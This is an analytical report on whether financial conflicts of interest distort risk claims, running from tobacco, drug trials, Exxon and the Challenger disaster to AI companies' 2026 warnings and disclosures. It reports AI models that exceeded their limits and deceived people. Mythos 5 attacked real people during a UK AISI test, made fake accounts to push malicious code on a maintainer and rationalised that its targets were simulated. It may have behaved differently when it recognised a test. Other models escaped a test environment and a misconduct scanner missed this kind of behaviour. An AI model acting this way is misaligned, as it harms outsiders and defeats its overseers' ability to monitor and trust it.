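Tobacco may be an extreme case, because a cigarette company that admitted the harm of passive smoking would have invited indoor smoking bans. Research on medicines involves more ordinary conflicts of interest and far more studies. Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

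Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled earlier results and found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find the product effective and 1.34 times as likely to draw a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of every 100 independent studies found a product effective, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. Lundh and colleagues rate the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The results on harms are the closest parallel to AI safety, but they come from only four papers, and the estimate of 1.37 has a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

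*Randomised trials in context* describes an analysis of 546 drug trials in which 85% of those with an industry sponsor had a favourable outcome, against 50% of those with a government sponsor. Comparisons like this don't prove that sponsorship caused the difference, because companies may mostly pay to test drugs that they have good reason to think will work.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoids this problem by looking at antidepressants and antipsychotics that were tested against each other in several trials with different funders. Wyeth, for example, paid for fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. It did better in one of the three trials with other funders. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when it was tested against the same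 competitors without that sponsorship.

Other evidence suggests that who controls a study matters more than who pays for it. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, describes a review of eight studies that compared the effects reported in industry-funded trials with those in other trials. On average the difference was not statistically significant. But in trials where the funder had a strong influence on design, conduct or analysis, the reported effects were 12% more favourable. Oostrom's larger figure may not hold for other medicines, because it comes only from psychiatric drugs, whose effects researchers measure largely by rating symptoms.

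### How sponsors get the results they want

A reader who checks a sponsored study for sloppy methods will often find none. Cochrane found no difference in how sponsored and other studies assigned patients to treatments or followed them up. Sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment). Lexchin, Bero and colleagues (2003), in *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, also found that the methods of industry-funded research were no worse than those of other research. They attributed the sponsored studies' favourable results to poor comparison treatments and selective publication.

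Companies influence research partly by choosing which questions get studied. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study of research projects sponsored by food companies. About 40% looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and 10% looked at highly processed food. Even if every project were accurate, the public would still hear too little about processed food.

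A sponsor can also choose what to compare its product with. A 2006 overview of industry-funded trials, described in the same article, found that most tested the drug against a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial cannot show that a rival's drug works better. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* adds that in the trials with unequal doses that researchers examined, the sponsor's drug was usually given at the higher dose.

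The tobacco company R.J. Reynolds did something similar with exposure to smoke. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, write that the company started and controlled the 16 Cities Study, which combined measurements from workplaces that restricted smoking and workplaces that did not. This made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home, and the industry could cite the result against restrictions. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond analyzed the data themselves and found that smoke-free workplaces would halve the total exposure of people who lived with smokers.

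A trial's sponsor may decide whether its results are published. Oostrom found that sponsored trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well, and that this link was much weaker for drugs without a sponsor. Of 163 antidepressant trials that researchers registered in advance between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in Oostrom's data. If unpublished trials resemble the few whose results Oostrom could find, publication bias might explain about 50% to 90% of the sponsorship effect, depending on how many trials are missing, though these are rough estimates with large errors. Observable differences in trial design explained about 4%, but that estimate is also imprecise.

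Like Milgrom's salesman, these sponsors choose which facts the buyer sees, but they can also limit what researchers disclose. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that contracts between companies and researchers sometimes restrict publication, and that the trial protocol does not always mention the restriction.

The last place bias can enter is the wording of the conclusion. According to Cochrane, sponsored studies were less likely than others to have conclusions that agreed with their results. Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, studied 192 trials that compared a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, with another drug. When the maker of the tested drug funded the trial, the odds of a favourable result were about 20 times as high, and the odds of a favourable conclusion were about 35 times as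 high. The sample is too small to put much weight on the difference between 20 and 35, but it is consistent with Cochrane's finding. Someone who reads only the conclusions therefore sees the most slanted part of the paper.

### What company staff knew

These studies compare published work by people with and without a stake. Documents from the oil company Exxon let us compare what a company's scientists forecast with what its leaders told the public. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. They found 16 temperature projections in twelve of the documents, dating from 1977 to 2003, and compared them with measured temperatures up to 2019.

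Ten of the 16 projections were consistent with the warming that followed. Twelve were consistent after adjusting for the difference between the greenhouse gas levels the scientists had assumed and the actual levels. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for academic and government models of the same era.

The company's public statements were very different. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent". An internal memo from 1988 had set out a strategy of emphasising uncertainty in the science, which suggests reporting bias, at least among the people who wrote and followed it. Even with their margins of error, the scientists' projections ruled out human activity causing no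 warming.

Exxon did not hide the science from other scientists. Five of the twelve documents were peer-reviewed papers, and academics knew as much as the company did. Four of the 16 projections were outside researchers' work that Exxon's scientists only passed on. The internal documents are also limited to those that have become public, and the rest might look different.

Two of the three researchers have an interest of their own, because they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell shares in those companies. This matters little when judging the accuracy of the projections, since anyone can compare the old graphs with the temperature record. It could have had more influence on which of Exxon's public statements they chose to quote.

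The physicist Richard Feynman found a similar gap at NASA, the US space agency, while serving on the commission that investigated the January 1986 accident in which the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven crew members. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He remarked that management's figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

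For the main engines alone, Feynman gives separate estimates of the chance of failure:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall, the NASA centre responsible for the engines | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Both rank and employer seem to matter here. The managers gave a far lower figure than the engineers who reported to them, and engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, gave a much lower figure than the customer's engineers. Rocketdyne's influence on its staff may explain the second difference. The table is based on a few interviews, some informal, which Feynman held after the accident, when engineers may have been more willing to admit danger.

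The shuttle's flight record was much closer to the engineers' estimate for the whole vehicle than to the managers'. *Challenger* was lost on the program's 25th flight. The chance of losing a shuttle by then was about 0.025% on the managers' estimate and 22% on the engineers'. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The engines never caused the loss of a shuttle, which fits the lower estimates of their risk better than the higher ones. If the chance of losing a shuttle to an engine failure had been 2 in 100 per flight, the chance of 135 flights without such a loss would have been only 7%. At 1 in 300, it would have been 64%. So the most pessimistic expert was probably too pessimistic, despite also being the most independent.

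Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. NASA may have wanted to assure the government of its success to keep its funding, or managers may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. The first would be reporting bias and the second knowledge bias, but Congress and the astronauts received the same wrong number in either case.

### Does disclosing a conflict repair the damage?

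Many journals now ask authors to disclose who paid them, so that readers can allow for possible bias. In the past, readers often could not do this. About three quarters of the passive-smoking reviews did not disclose their funding, according to BMJ. Davis (2008), in *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*, used industry documents and court testimony to show that the company had written two reports published under the name of an advertising association, with a marketing professor as editor. The professor then presented the reports' findings to the US Congress.

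Disclosure can also change what the speaker says. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had estimators guess the value of a jar of coins they had seen briefly from a distance. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses, and each received a suggestion from an adviser who had studied the jar more closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimator guessed accurately suggested about $16.50 on average, while those who earned more when the estimator guessed high suggested about $20. Advisers with that second incentive suggested about $24 when the estimator was told about it. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they did worse than estimators who weren't told.

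Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers who expect their advice to be discounted may exaggerate it to compensate. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned about their conflict of interest. The participants were strangers playing for small sums, with no reputation to protect, so the experiment shows that disclosure can backfire but not how often it does.

Later experiments found conditions that make disclosure work better or worse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would seem to accuse the adviser of bias. The pressure eased when they could decide in private or when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein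 let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and their advice was less biased as a result.

People who read about AI in the news can decide in private and feel no need to be polite to a chief executive, so the pressure to comply should be weak. But they still have to guess how much to discount a claim because of who employs the speaker. Doctors face the same problem with drug trials. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed doctors summaries of invented trials and found that the doctors trusted the industry-funded ones less, whether the methods were rigorous or poor. Discounting all industry-funded trials in this way penalises good studies along with bad ones.

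A rule that limits what sponsors can hide may do more than a label that warns readers. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients, which made it harder to hide a bad result. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect shrank after then and was smaller among registered trials, although other rules and habits were changing at the same time.

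Joel Lexchin, a co-author of the Cochrane review, was much gloomier when an earlier edition came out. He told CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, that a decade of changes "haven't made any difference". That edition covered research published up to about 2010, so it probably included few trials that had started under the new rule. Oostrom's comparison is better evidence of the rule's effect, at least for psychiatric drugs. The equivalent rule for an AI company would be to announce its safety tests for a model before running them, then publish every result.

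### What carries over to AI

In all these cases, money pushed the stated risk down or the stated benefit up. That supports giving little weight to an AI company's reassurance, but how little depends on how freely the company can choose what it says. Tobacco-funded reviewers could say almost anything, and their reassurance was nearly worthless. Drug companies answer to regulators who examine their trials, and the distortion in their studies is much smaller. A safety test that an AI company publishes with its full method is more like a drug study, so it deserves more weight than an executive's assurance in an interview that the product is safe, which is more like a tobacco review.

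Staff also often knew more about the risks than their firm admitted, and senior managers gave the most reassuring account. If engineers at an AI company privately rate a danger much higher than its executives do in public, the Exxon and shuttle cases are a reason to side with the engineers. Selection makes this reason weaker than it looks. We know about Exxon because journalists obtained its documents, and about NASA because a shuttle exploded. A company whose managers and engineers agreed, and were right, would not have become famous. The drug research mostly avoids this problem because it counts ordinary trials, and it finds a much milder bias.

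Some AI company leaders do not fit the pattern, since they say publicly that the risks are high. Dario Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 25%, whereas the history of Exxon would lead us to expect a chief executive to play down the risk. The older cases can therefore help a listener judge AI leaders' reassurances but are almost no help in judging their warnings.

The other difference is that nobody can check claims about AI catastrophe against outcomes. Supran and colleagues had decades of temperature records, and NASA had 135 shuttle flights. People in the 1980s could also ask academics about warming, who had the same science as Exxon and less reason to play it down, but academics today do not see an AI company's unreleased models.

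## Do AI companies warn about their products to sell them?

Many critics of the AI industry think its leaders warn of catastrophe simply because it is good for business. This explanation, the marketing account, has three versions, and a person can accept one and reject the others. A warning may advertise how powerful a product is, lead to rules that hurt rivals more than the company that asked for them, or draw attention away from harm AI is already doing.

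### The case that fear sells

In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts but calls them frightening. For example, a writer who warns that social media companies can control people's minds endorses what those companies tell advertisers. Vinsel was complaining about academics and journalists, most of whom had nothing to sell. The view that AI companies' warnings are marketing extends his idea to the companies themselves. On this view, an executive who worries aloud that a model might escape human control is also telling customers and investors that the model is extraordinarily capable.

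OpenAI gave critics an early example in February 2019, when it announced a text generator called GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear that people would misuse it. The decision drew far more press coverage than most research releases get. OpenAI published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, made the best-known argument about regulation in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He took it from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported American bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists had moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted to close their legal competition for a day. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation required licences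 that start-ups could not afford. The argument doesn't require anyone to lie, because the chief executives can profit from other people's sincere warnings.

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" to leave a few companies in control of AI. LeCun and Andreessen also had interests at stake. Meta was giving away models for anyone to run, a practice that strict rules might have ended, and Andreessen's firm owned stakes in the industry he was defending.

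Critics with no financial stake in AI companies have mostly argued that the warnings are a distraction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and said it drew regulators' attention away from biased algorithms, exploited workers and stolen data. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, the institute's founder, Timnit Gebru, and two others had made much the same case two months earlier, in reply to an open letter asking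 for a six-month pause in AI development. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called the extinction statement bluffing, though he thought most of the signatories meant well.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied that it would be reckless to ignore present harms and also reckless to attend only to them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have since tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In experiments with about 10,800 people, those who read about catastrophic AI became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms such as bias. That result concerns readers' worries, and long-term risks may still crowd out present ones in legislatures, where time for hearings and bills is limited.

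The accusation returned with more force in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. An opinion writer for The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares and that OpenAI had just claimed the lead with a new model. The writer argued that a company in that position gains from a panic because a dangerous product looks powerful and new rules could eliminate competitors. As evidence of coordination, the article cited a researcher's finding that officers of three campaign groups had shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes, and that Jaan Tallinn, a leading investor in Anthropic, had funded all three groups or their affiliates.

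AI campaigners would probably share such a post within minutes whether or not anybody had arranged it, so their speed is little evidence of coordination. The shared donor is a better reason to expect the groups to think alike than to suspect a plot. The writer also said that the concerns deserved to be taken seriously whatever the motive. President Trump went further on 14 September and called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. The marketing account cannot support that claim, because at most it shows that a company would warn whether or not the danger was real, which would make the warning no evidence either way.

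### Reasons to doubt it

Several founders stated the worry before they had anything to sell. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2011 that the chance of human extinction soon after AI reached human level was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". DeepMind was then about a year old and had no product. In February 2015, ten months before the launch of OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, though the paper covers much smaller accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase.

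These dates are evidence against the idea that companies invented the fear to sell products, but they don't rule out that companies exaggerate it. OpenAI and Anthropic both presented themselves to early recruits and donors as the careful alternative to another AI developer, so a sincere fear became part of their pitch.

A warning can also hurt the company that gives it. Axios reported that the big AI companies were "in full panic" after Coxon's resignation, and that their worst case was both parties rushing to slow or stop AI before the November elections. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first". Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed banning superintelligence, called senators to a briefing, and even Ted Cruz, a Republican usually wary of AI rules, said the industry needed guardrails. A company might warn about AI to win rules that help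 it, but it would not want its own work stopped. Still, the reaction surprised the companies, so it is weak evidence of why they spoke. Better evidence will be whether their leaders keep warning now that they have seen the result.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Defenders of the companies can cite the suit as proof that speaking candidly carries legal risk. But the suit also points to a motive that Andreessen's argument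 leaves out, since rivals who all agreed to slow down would save a great deal of money on computing power while their customers waited longer for better products.

The third reply is that leaders may warn because they have seen something. Axios makes this point about unreleased models, and outsiders could check it in one case. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, an alliance with rival laboratories and other companies to test the model's use in cybersecurity. Some commentators dismissed the announcement as marketing hype. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and sells nothing, then examined Mythos Preview and judged it "a step up" over earlier models, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. AISI also found that the model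 could not complete "Cooling Tower", one of its two simulated networks for practice attacks. About a month later a newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the other network in 6 of 10. No earlier model had completed both.

Anthropic's alarm about Mythos was therefore accurate, and it was probably good advertising as well. To judge such warnings, a listener needs to know how often companies make them about models that turn out to be ordinary. GPT-2 is an example of a model that did, but with Mythos as the only other case, there are too few to estimate a rate.

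### What each account should lead us to see

The two accounts differ about what companies will do when the audience, the politics or the stakes change.

| Where to look | If warnings are mainly marketing | If the worry is mainly genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Private and public talk | Stronger in public | At least as strong in private |
| Investors and the general public | Prominent to investors, who pay for power | Much the same to both, or softer to investors |
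| Lobbying | Support for rules that fall on rivals | Support for rules that also bind the company |
| The months before a share offering | More alarm | No change, or less on lawyers' advice |
| The company's own failures | Publicity for those that show off power | Disclosure even of those that impress nobody |

What AI leaders say in private is evidence against the marketing explanation. Axios reporters say they ask almost every AI leader in private what worries them most, and that nearly all name an engineered pathogen. The reporters add that the leaders say the same in public, "in more careful ways". Coxon made a similar observation about executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Hendrycks said in 2023 that many people had privately voiced fears they had not stated openly. Coxon and Hendrycks both wanted the public to be alarmed, so the reporters are the better witnesses, although executives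 know they are talking to a reporter even in private.

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about AI-derived bioweapons with the AI chiefs of Microsoft and Meta. A warning signed by five competitors gives none of them an advertising edge over the other four. It could still help all five against smaller developers who give their models away, since openly released models are the hardest to keep from someone making a bioweapon.

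Anthropic's prospectus describes AI risk more mildly than its chief executive has in public, where he estimated it at 10% to 25%. If the company were using fear to sell itself, the prospectus should have included that figure. Its absence is only moderately strong evidence against that explanation, because securities lawyers cut anything vivid from a prospectus, whatever the executives think.

The companies' lobbying records differ. In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate committee for a new agency to license the most capable models, which fits Andreessen's charge that some AI executives are "bootleggers" who warn of risk to win rules that shield them from competitors. A month later *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the "high-risk" category in the EU's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that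 would have made developers of the costliest models take precautions against catastrophe. By May 2025, with a new administration hostile to regulation, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". That August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm helped launch a political fund of more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

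OpenAI's record looks more like that of a company that warns about AI's dangers but resists specific rules that would bind it, and whose support for regulation shifts with the political climate, than like regulatory capture or sincere alarm. A company seeking capture would not have fought the rules when they arrived, and the record does not fit a worry strong enough to determine the company's policy.

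Anthropic has been steadier. It asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, then told California's governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed a successor, SB 53, which reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties apply to Anthropic but not to most start-ups, so they do the opposite of protecting large companies from small ones, though a company that already has a safety team will find them cheaper to meet than its large rivals will.

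Disclosures made in the months before a share offering are the hardest to interpret. Anthropic published bad news about its models on 30 July, 9 September, 9 October and 23 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. These disclosures could be read as marketing, a run of stories about AI that can hack. But a company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to disclose its problems early, since investors can sue over what it concealed. We would expect the same timing under either explanation, so the timing is almost no help in choosing between them, and the content of the disclosures is more useful.

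### One incident, two accounts

On 28 July 2026 security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems during a routine test of models' hacking ability. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off some of their safety filters. In 10 of 122 test runs, models had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and made fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer never did.

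On 23 October the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis, and the two broadly agree on how bad the incident was. The institute wrote that nobody came to harm but that it was "still a serious incident" (UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026)). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the unauthorised actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and calls the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". A firm that wanted to advertise would have done better to stress the model's ingenuity, because dishonesty is a poor selling point for software that companies are supposed to trust with their email.

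Anthropic's language grew harsher as its investigation went on and as more outsiders obtained the records. When the institute first disclosed the incident on 4 August, the company called for "a broader conversation" about safe ways to test ever more capable agents, which turned attention to the testing (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic had revealed three break-ins of its own and described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, according to Forkast.

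In August the institute accepted part of the blame, saying that its own design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Its October study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined the model's share. The researchers recreated the episode in simulation and added more and more information to show that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 increasingly said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm somebody, but it still attacked when they let it carry on with its task. Even after they added a section to its working notes telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 trials. In its reasoning it often claimed, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated, which the researchers call motivated reasoning. Most of the other models they tested, including two from OpenAI, showed a milder gap between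 answers and actions.

The institute and Anthropic differ on why newer models behave better. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, while the institute cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks from Claude Opus 5.5 in the recreated episode, but they think its awareness of being evaluated may explain part of the improvement. The explanation matters to customers because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may not do so in ordinary use.

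This resembles the drug trials, where sponsored studies are slanted more in their conclusions than in their data. The facts in the two documents match, but the company's interpretation is more favorable to the products it now sells. The institute also has an interest, because a fault in the model's character is less embarrassing to a testing body than a fault in its own test. But it had already admitted a fault in its test, which makes its account of the model's character easier to believe.

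The agreement between the two teams deserves somewhat less weight than it would if they had worked independently. They shared findings as they worked, and a small number of researchers on each side read the unredacted records. Järviniemi and colleagues published on the same day as Anthropic, so the company also knew while writing that a government body held the transcripts and would contradict any flattering version. Its candour here is therefore weak evidence that it would be candid without that check. An independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, may be more informative, since METR will have the records and had no part in the test.

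In its study of the earlier break-ins, Anthropic acknowledged that the software it uses to scan for misconduct would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look legitimate. This admission did more for Anthropic's credibility than the harsh adjectives, because it gives customers no reason to buy the model.

### What came out late

Anthropic's disclosures about its own tests are a better guide to its habits, since no government institute had announced those incidents first. The company found the first three break-ins by scanning roughly 141,000 test records. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that this scan missed some records, and that a fourth break-in, from January, turned up in August while staff were assembling material to send to METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and reported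 no other case as severe. Disclosing the mistake counts in the company's favour, but it might not have found the mistake without the outside review.

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions by Claude models on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune (October 2026) reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the police had marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

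This episode is hard to explain as marketing. A false murder tip from a cheap model doesn't make the product look powerful, wins no customers and annoys a police force. A company that disclosed failures only to show off would have left it out. The episode fits better with the older suspicion that companies keep quiet about trouble. The police learned about the tip two months late, and the company chose when to publish and chose the word "minimal".

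Another decision that autumn supports the same conclusion. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without first submitting it to the UK institute, the first time it had bypassed the British testers, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. This was about a month after the institute had embarrassed the company. The company had not shut the institute out, since the institute included Mythos 5.1 in its simulated tests in October, but tests after release could not change what the company had shipped.

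The record gives little support to the idea that AI companies make up dangers to sell products. They appear to be more alarmed in private than in public, they soften the message for investors, and they publish some unflattering failures. There is more support for the narrower charge that companies choose which dangers to discuss, when to discuss them and how to explain them. The dangers that make a product sound powerful are the easiest to discuss. A company's report that its model did something bad therefore deserves real weight, and its explanation of why the next model won't do the same deserves less.

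### Whom the public trusts

Most Americans were sceptical of AI companies well before the events of 2026. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of US adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. So did 55% of the AI experts Pew surveyed. About 60% of experts at universities lacked confidence, against 39% of those at private firms. The comparison cannot show whether company staff knew something reassuring or had adopted their employers' self-image.

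Confidence in a company's conduct is also different from belief in its warnings, so two people who give Pew the same answer may disagree about the warnings. One may think AI companies are reckless and find their warnings more convincing for that reason, because a reckless company would rather not admit to danger. The other may distrust the companies so much that they take every warning as an advertisement.

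## What is a warning worth from someone still employed at an AI company?

In July 2026 more than a thousand current staff of frontier AI companies signed a careful letter warning the public in terms their employers could endorse. In September, after a colleague resigned, a few staff posted much blunter warnings under their own names.

### What the July letter asked for

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of about 150 words published on 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition deters each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down now,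 and they do not mention extinction.

People with quite different opinions signed the statement. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed without knowing whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed but opposes stopping. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A signature shows only that someone thinks it is worth having the option to slow down. Seventy people had also left personal comments by the end of the first day, and these are better evidence of how worried a signatory is.

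Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that rates the danger very high, complained that the letter was too soft. For example, the public could take "emerging risks" to mean AI models that break out of tests, while the signatories meant machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was justified by the number of signatures. Either way, a reader learns less from a text that a thousand people will accept than from what most of them would say alone.

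The letter was also partly a response to news that outsiders could read. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The signatories' claim about automated research deserves a good deal of weight, though, because staff know how much of their own work AI already does. In June, Anthropic had said that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

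### Who signed, and what it cost them

The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that evening has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 elsewhere. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reported a total of 1,324 by 2 August, and *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported nearly 1,400 by 10 September.

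Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees that each company had on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces the figures:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| Together | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

These shares are approximate because LinkedIn profiles don't give exact staff counts. DeepMind's true share is probably below 1.9%, since some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind. If the later signatures came from the same companies in the same proportions, the combined share had risen to about 5% by September.

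Senior people signed at a much higher rate than that. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed along with four people listed as co-founders, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The first day's list did not include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, or anyone from Elon Musk's xAI. But a missing name is weak evidence of disagreement. Sam Altman did not sign, yet he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and had discussed with the White House the need to pace AI.

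Signing carried little risk at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose employees supplied three quarters of the first day's signatures. Both companies endorsed the letter, so an engineer who signed it was publicly agreeing with management. The request also suits companies that lead the field, because rules that slow every company equally would keep them ahead. Signing may have been riskier at Google and Meta. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Nearly a quarter of all signatories withheld their names, so some evidently feared repercussions from managers, colleagues or strangers online.

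Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the agreement was striking because the companies are bitter rivals. Their rivalry makes it unlikely that one company arranged the letter to gain an edge. But all of them would gain if the government took responsibility for a problem that none of them wants to solve at its own expense. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signatories did not want a pause at all.

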